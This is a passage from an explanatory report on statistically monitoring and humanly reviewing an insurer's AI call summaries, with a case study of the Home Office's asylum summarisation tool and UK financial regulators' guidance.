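The tolerance is the largest increase the organisation is willing to accept. Both ranges have to allow for chance, and their width depends on the method used to calculate them. With 2,000 baseline audits, Hoeffding's inequality, a simple and very general formula, would put the top of the insurer's baseline range about 3 points above the measured rate, so a true rise from 3.5% to 6% could never cause an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend methods that use low variation in the results to give much narrower ranges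 when defects are rare.

Their rule can also be slow to detect a change in a system that has been running for a long time. When the error rate can vary, the current rate in the formula is an average over the whole period since monitoring began. Suppose the insurer has 50 weeks at 3.5% and the rate then doubles to 7%. With a tolerance of one point, the average would take 20 more weeks to reach 4.5%, even if the insurer could measure it perfectly. The insurer can shorten this delay by starting a new test every month or quarter, but it must then divide its allowance for false alarms among the tests.

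Alarms for harmful changes need human verdicts, which are scarce. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines the same rule with prediction-powered inference to make better use of those verdicts. An inaccurate automated checker can delay the alarm, but the limit on false alarms still holds as long as people check a fresh random sample in every round.

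Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose testing first whether the data have changed, and testing performance only if they have. They wrote about programs that make medical predictions, not language models. For a call summariser, testing in this order would miss a supplier's update that made summaries worse while the calls stayed the same, so the insurer should audit every week even if the first test finds no change.

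### Finding the cause by rerunning calls

After an alarm for harm, the insurer needs to know whether the calls or the call summariser changed. It should first confirm that the checker and the reviewers have not changed. To test the reviewers, it can mix summaries they marked months ago into the current batch, without telling them which ones, and see whether they give the same verdicts.

It can then separate the remaining causes by running stored calls from before the alarm through today's system, and today's calls through the previous version. Reviewers mark the results without knowing which version produced them.

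Both experiments produce drafts that no handler has corrected, so the insurer has to compare them with other drafts, not with filed summaries. If handlers correct 30% of defective drafts, the defect rates of 12% and 18% for filed summaries of storm claims correspond to about 17% and 26% for drafts. The table shows what the insurer would find for four possible causes of a rise in the rate for filed summaries. The first three raise it to 18%. The fourth could raise it to about 17% at most, even if handlers corrected nothing.

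| Cause of the rise | Stored calls, today's system | Today's calls, previous version | Today's calls, today's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The calls became harder | 17% | 26% | 26% |
| A new model is worse on all storm claims | 26% | 17% | 26% |
| A new model is worse only on calls affected by the new wording | 17% | 17% | 26% |
| Handlers correct fewer errors | 17% | 17% | 17% |

The third row shows why one experiment is not enough. An insurer that reran only its stored calls would find nothing wrong with the new model, because none of those calls involves the new wording. In the fourth row, the drafts are as good as before and only the filed summaries are worse, so replacing the model would not help.

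Reviewers also have to judge each summary by the rules in force at the time of the call. The summary of a stored call from October doesn't need to mention a roof inspection, because the policy did not require one then. If reviewers applied November's rules to it, today's system would appear to have deteriorated on old calls.

Running the same calls through both versions gives a more precise comparison than using a separate sample for each. Suppose the insurer runs 200 of today's storm claims through both, and the previous version produces 34 defective drafts while today's produces 52. If 26 calls have a defective draft from both versions, the previous version alone failed on 8 and today's alone failed on 26. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time. If the same totals came from two separate samples of 200 calls, the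 evidence would be weaker, because equally good versions would differ by at least that much about 3% of the time.

If the system is at fault, the insurer can change one component at a time. It can run today's language model on a transcript from the old speech recogniser, then run the old language model on a transcript from today's recogniser. If the errors appear only with the new transcripts, the recogniser is the likely cause. Because language models can produce different summaries of the same call, the insurer should run each combination several times before blaming a small difference on one component.

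The insurer can run these experiments only if it has kept recordings of storm calls and a working copy of the previous system. It will have deleted the recordings after 90 days unless it had grounds to keep them in its reference set. It can keep its own prompts and settings, as NatWest does, but it cannot run a rented model that the supplier has withdrawn. In that case, it can still run stored calls through the new system and compare the results with the old drafts, which will reveal a general decline, but it cannot directly test whether the old model would also have failed on this week's calls. The best time to run both models on the same storm calls is therefore before the old one is retired.

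## When and how people review summaries

When something about a call looks doubtful, a reviewer checks that call's summary and corrects the customer's file if needed. When an alarm suggests that the defect rate has risen, reviewers check randomly chosen calls to assess the summariser as a whole. Repairing or replacing a faulty model is a separate task from correcting the files that already contain its errors.

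The most obvious reason to review a single summary is that the automatic checker has flagged it, for example for saying "A roofer has stopped the leak". The checker cannot flag "fifty tiles" because that matches the transcript, but many speech recognisers give each word a confidence score. If "fifty" has a low score, someone can replay those few seconds of the recording. The insurer should apply this rule only to numbers, names and negations, since a twelve-minute call will have many unclear words that don't matter.

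Some calls, such as those about medical equipment, consent or a large payment, need a review even without a flag because an error could do serious harm. The insurer has to identify these calls from the transcript because a summary can omit the detail that makes a call high-risk. The summary of Hale's first call, for example, left out her mother's breathing machine.

### Setting a threshold from costs

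A review is worthwhile if the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

p × r × L > c

The threshold for p is c ÷ (r × L), where p is the chance that the summary is defective, c is the cost of the review, r is the chance that the reviewer corrects the defect, and L is the average loss from an uncorrected defect.

Suppose a ten-minute review costs £5, reviewers correct 80% of defects, and an uncorrected defect costs £100 on average, including customers' losses. Review is then worth its cost when the chance of a defect exceeds 5 ÷ (0.8 × 100), or about 6%. The table applies these invented costs to the insurer's checker, which flags 80% of defective summaries and passes 95% of sound ones.

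| Summary | Chance of a defect | Loss prevented by a £5 review | Review it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, ordinary week | 37% | £29 | Yes |
| Passed, ordinary week | 0.8% | £0.61 | No |
| Passed, but an error would cost £1,000 | 0.8% | £6.10 | Yes |
| Passed storm claim, new policy wording | 4.4% | £3.50 | No |
| The same, if the checker's sensitivity falls to 50% | 10% | £8.30 | Yes |

The last two rows show why the insurer cannot keep using the same list of calls to review. The costs have not changed, but the checker now misses so many defects that every storm claim needs a review.

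The average loss from a defect is the hardest figure to estimate, so the insurer can calculate a break-even value instead. In an ordinary week, reviewing a passed summary is worthwhile only if a defect costs more than about £820 on average. Managers may find it easier to judge whether the loss is above or below that figure than to estimate it exactly.

A checker's score is not a probability, even if it runs from 0 to 1. To convert it into one, the insurer can group audited summaries with similar scores and calculate the share in each group that reviewers found defective. This conversion also goes out of date. Even if the checker works exactly as before, the share of flagged summaries that are defective rises from 37% in the ordinary week to 62% in the storm week with new wording.

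### Thresholds with an error guarantee

An insurer may prefer to guarantee that reviewers will see a certain share of defective summaries, whatever the cost. Conformal methods can do this with any checker that produces a score. To have reviewers see at least 90% of defective summaries, on average, the insurer would take these steps:

1. Collect 99 summaries that people have found defective in random audits, and record the checker's score for each. A higher score means a more suspicious summary.
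2. Put the scores in order and use the tenth lowest as the threshold.
3. Send every new summary with that score or a higher one to a reviewer.

If the next defective summary comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions among the 99 others, so it has a 10 in 100 chance of falling below the tenth lowest. In general, to miss at most a share α of defective summaries, the insurer sets the cutoff at the k-th lowest of n scores, where k is α × (n + 1) rounded down. With fewer than nine defective summaries and α at 10%, k is zero and people have to review every summary.

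The guarantee holds however poor the checker is, but a poor checker makes the threshold so low that reviewers have to check most calls. The 90% is an average over many possible sets of 99 defective summaries. Any one set will usually produce a threshold that catches between about 83% and 95% of defective summaries. At a defect rate of 3.5%, finding 99 of them would take about 2,800 random audits, or 14 weeks at 200 a week.

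Selective review offers a different guarantee, about the summaries that nobody reviews. The insurer might want to be 95% confident that no more than 1% of them are defective. It could establish this by auditing 299 randomly chosen summaries from below the threshold and finding no defects, since that would happen only 5% of the time if the true rate were 1%. But in an ordinary week 0.8% of unreviewed summaries are defective, so an audit of 299 would find no defects only about one time in ten. The insurer would usually need a larger audit, or a lower threshold and more reviews. If it tries several thresholds on the same audit, it also has to allow for the greater chance that one of them passes by luck.

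Both methods assume that new summaries resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and drift can break this assumption. In the storm week with new wording, the defect rate among passed summaries rises to 2.1%, so the 1% guarantee fails even if the checker still catches 80% of defects. The conformal guarantee still holds when the defect rate rises, but it fails if defective summaries start getting lower scores, as they might when phone lines are bad.

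A separate threshold for each type of call protects against a change in the call mix but not against new policy wording, because none of the older summaries was defective for omitting a roof inspection. After an alarm, the insurer should stop relying on either guarantee until it has audited enough recent calls to set the threshold again.

### A storm week with too few reviewers

Reviewing the ordinary week's 763 flagged summaries takes 127 hours at ten minutes each, which requires between three and four full-time reviewers. Ten minutes is long enough to read a summary and replay the doubtful passages, but not to hear a twelve-minute call in full. In the storm week with new wording, the 2,380 flagged summaries take 397 hours and require almost eleven full-time reviewers. The checker also misses 70 defective summaries in the ordinary week and 368 in the storm week.

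Suppose the insurer has only 150 hours for these reviews, enough for 900 summaries. The number of defective summaries reviewers see depends on how the insurer chooses those 900.

| Choice of 900 summaries in the storm week | Expected number defective |
|---|---|
| Random calls of every type | 83 |
| Random storm claims | 162 |
| Flagged summaries, in order of arrival | 557 |
| Flagged storm claims only | 701 |

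Reviewing flagged storm claims finds the most defects per hour, because 78% of their summaries are defective, compared with 25% for flagged routine calls. But if some defects do much more harm than others, the insurer should prioritise calls by expected loss. A flagged routine call about consent with a possible loss of £1,000 has an expected loss of £250, compared with £78 for a flagged storm claim with a possible loss of £100. The insurer should therefore review the consent call first, even though its summary is probably sound. Deadlines matter too, since a review next week would be too late to help keep a promise to ring Hale by five o'clock today.

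The insurer could also halve the time for each review and cover 1,800 flags. This finds more errors than fully reviewing 900 flags in order of arrival only if the shorter reviews catch more than half as many errors per defective summary as full reviews do.

Overtime or staff from other teams would be better than rationing reviews through a stricter queue. If reviewers check 900 flagged storm claims, another 1,480 flagged summaries remain, and about 771 of them are defective. Reviewing those 1,480 would cost £7,400 and prevent about £62,000 of losses at the assumed costs.

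The random audit has to continue during the storm because a manager who saw only the review queue would mistake a drop in the checker's sensitivity for an improvement in the summaries. If sensitivity fell to 50%, the checker would flag 1,828 summaries instead of 2,380, which would save 92 hours of review, but it would miss 920 defective summaries instead of 368.

### How to carry out a review

Listening before reading, as in random audits, also works for flagged summaries, but the reviewer replays only the doubtful passage. The reviewer's screen shows the time of the passage but hides the flagged statement and the checker's verdict. The reviewer writes down what they hear, such as "fifteen tiles", and only then opens the summary. Reading first is quicker and is good enough for faults visible in the text, such as a missing heading.

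A second reviewer should not see the first one's verdict, and should check some summaries that the first reviewer passed. A second reviewer who checks only the failures can overturn false alarms but can't find errors the first reviewer missed. In the earlier example, a single reviewer's mistakes raised the recorded defect rate from 3.5% to 5.1%. A second review of the failures alone would lower it to 2.9%, below the true 3.5%. For flagged summaries, the insurer could reserve second reviews for borderline cases, cases with serious consequences and a random share of the passes.

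Reviewers also need a written standard that settles the difficult questions before they start:

- which errors count as serious, with examples for each type of call
- whether a reasonable inference passes
- which omissions make a summary defective
- how each score affects the final verdict
- what to do when a passage is unintelligible or the recording has a gap
- who decides when two reviewers disagree

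The standard also needs a version number and a date.

### Acting on the results

The first step is to correct the customer's record. In Hale's case, the insurer would change fifty tiles to fifteen, keep the old text with the reason for the change, and tell anyone who has acted on the error, such as a contractor who has ordered fifty tiles. It should also check the summaries of her later calls, because a handler may have read the wrong number back to her.

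If the error came from a shared fault, the insurer has to find the other affected files before the recordings expire. Logs of the model, prompt and recogniser versions narrow the search to certain dates. In the storm week with new wording, reviewing all 8,000 storm claims would take 1,333 hours. Because the insurer knows what the summaries are likely to omit, it could instead search for calls whose transcripts contain words such as "inspection" and "roofer" but whose summaries mention neither. If that left 1,200 calls, the reviews would take 200 hours. A random sample of the remaining calls would show whether the search had missed many faulty summaries.

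While it repairs the fault, the insurer can withhold summaries of one type of call and have handlers write those notes themselves. If the summariser saves three and a half minutes a call, withholding 8,000 storm summaries adds 467 hours of work, more than reviewing every flag that week would take. Handlers' own notes would also contain errors. The insurer could instead keep the summaries but require handlers to enter the date of the last roof inspection by hand. At 15 seconds a call, that would take 33 hours.

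Returning to an earlier version helps only if the new version caused the problem. October's prompt, for example, would also omit roof inspections, as November's does. The insurer should rerun current calls through the earlier version before switching back.

### The Home Office's asylum summaries

Britain's Home Office provides a rare public example of checks on summaries in live use. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses written asylum interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages, for the officials who decide whether to grant asylum. The Home Office does not use AI to transcribe the interviews, according to *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a series of written answers to Parliament by Alex Norris, then the responsible minister.

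The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week pilots in 2024. Officials with the summary tool spent 23 minutes less per case reviewing transcripts than a comparison group. Technical specialists checked every summary before use and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or lacked information. In a survey with 26 usable responses, 23% of users (probably six people) were not fully confident in the remaining summaries. Some users also disliked that the summaries had no references to the transcript, so they had to search for the passage behind each statement.

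The evaluation found no effect on the quality of decisions, but specialists had already approved the summaries, so this finding is not evidence about unreviewed model output. The evaluation recommended continuous monitoring after any wider rollout to make sure accuracy stayed the same.

The Home Office's summarising tool went into general use in April 2026, and specialists checked 203 summaries between then and July. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports, from a freedom-of-information response, that 139 passed and 45 failed, which leaves 19 unexplained. At a second stage, specialists examined 56 summaries and failed 30. The first-stage failure rate is 22% of all summaries checked, or 24% of those with a reported result, and the second-stage rate is 54%.

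| Calculation | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| First-stage failures among all 203 | 22% |
| The same, if the 19 unexplained summaries also failed | 32% |
| Second-stage failures among all 203 | 15% |
| Second-stage failures among the 56 examined | 54% |

The campaign organisation Open Rights Group uses the figures of 22% and 15% but found it unclear exactly how summaries were failed, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. If the second stage rechecked only doubtful cases, 15% could be too low, because nobody would have rechecked the summaries that had already passed.

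The specialists also scored relevance, but under the rule Illingworth quotes, a poor relevance score could not fail a summary. A summary could therefore pass if it described an applicant's journey accurately and at length but said little about the arrest that made the applicant flee. An official who relied on it to recall the case would misunderstand the case.

Officials could report bad summaries to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Illingworth argues that this number reflects the inbox more than the quality of the summaries. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026) reports that the 203 checks covered only 0.3% of the summaries produced, which implies an estimated total of about 70,000. If 22% of those were faulty, there would have been about 15,000 faulty summaries, or roughly 2,200 for every report to the inbox.

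A random sample of 203 gives nearly the same margin of error for 70,000 summaries as for 7,000, in this case a range of about 17% to 28%, so the criticism that 0.3% is too small a share is only partly right. The sample is too small to compare many nationalities or types of case, and it does not protect the applicants whose summaries nobody checked. It is also unclear whether the sample was random.

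The figures of 9% and 22% do not show that the tool got worse. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap between two samples of a few hundred, but the way summaries were selected also changed. The pilot covered every summary from two units chosen because they were available, while the later checks sampled summaries from general use. Different groups of specialists may also have applied different standards, and *One note in three* found that this can change an error rate severalfold. To test for a trend, the Home Office could mix pilot summaries with recent ones and have the same reviewers mark them all under one standard, without knowing the dates.

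A 22% failure rate is serious even without a trend. In the 2024 pilot, specialists removed faulty summaries before officials saw them, but in 2026 most summaries reached officials without that check. Losing this safeguard may matter more than any change in the model.

The Home Office says the tool only assists officials and cannot decide a case. Norris told Parliament that officials must read all the evidence before deciding, and that regular quality checks cover whether they considered every document. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* objects that officials do not have to verify the summary against the transcript. Both accounts can be true, because an official can read the transcript without comparing it with the summary line by line. The safeguard depends on how thoroughly officials read, and the tool probably replaces some rereading, since it saves 23 minutes of transcript review.

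The existing quality checks were also weak before the rollout. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) reports that the units deciding cases were missing their target, which was for 75% of decisions to be of satisfactory quality. The inspectors put the share at 54% for the year to October 2025, while the Home Office put it at 62%, and nobody could reconcile the two figures. Senior caseworkers were supposed to check the specialists who assess quality, but in some units they did not. Where they did, only 38% of the checks on decisions were satisfactory. These results concern human decisions and interviews, not AI summaries, but a quality system this weak is a poor substitute for checking the summaries directly.

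Applicants can't easily fill the gap, because the Home Office does not tell them that it uses the tool. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office, which rules on disputes over public information, decided that the Home Office could withhold information about its evaluation of the pilots. The Home Office plans no independent audit because the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration" (quoted by Illingworth). That is a weak reason to wait, since errors in early use still affect applicants. The Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend the tool and commission an independent audit.

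### What financial regulators expect

*Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) is Britain's most detailed official guidance on monitoring models. It comes from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. Its five principles for managing the risks of models apply to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. They do not cover most insurers' call summarisers, but an insurer can still borrow the approach.

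*BoE model risk rule may drive real-time monitoring of AI*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, reports that the Bank of England's rules require banks to repeat performance tests on models that adjust themselves as new data arrive. A rented language model usually does not adjust itself to an insurer's calls, but its supplier can change it, which is an equally good reason to repeat the tests.

The PRA discussed AI with 21 firms in October 2025, according to the Bank of England's *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025). In an April 2026 letter to the Chancellor, the Bank's deputy governors Breeden and Woods say those meetings covered independent validation and ongoing model monitoring, among other subjects. They also report that most participants in a separate series of discussions saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. Insurers had their own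 session in that series. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records support from all the groups for the PRA's existing, principles-based framework.

The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat customers, has taken a similar approach. A table by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists no new AI rules from the authority. Its existing rules apply, including the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The authority has indicated that it will publish examples of good and bad practice at the end of 2026.

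Hale's insurer has to decide for itself how many calls to audit, how often to rerun its reference set and what defect rate to accept, because general principles don't settle these choices. It should record its reasons before the storm season, when a manager under pressure might be tempted to raise the acceptable defect rate instead of finding more reviewers.
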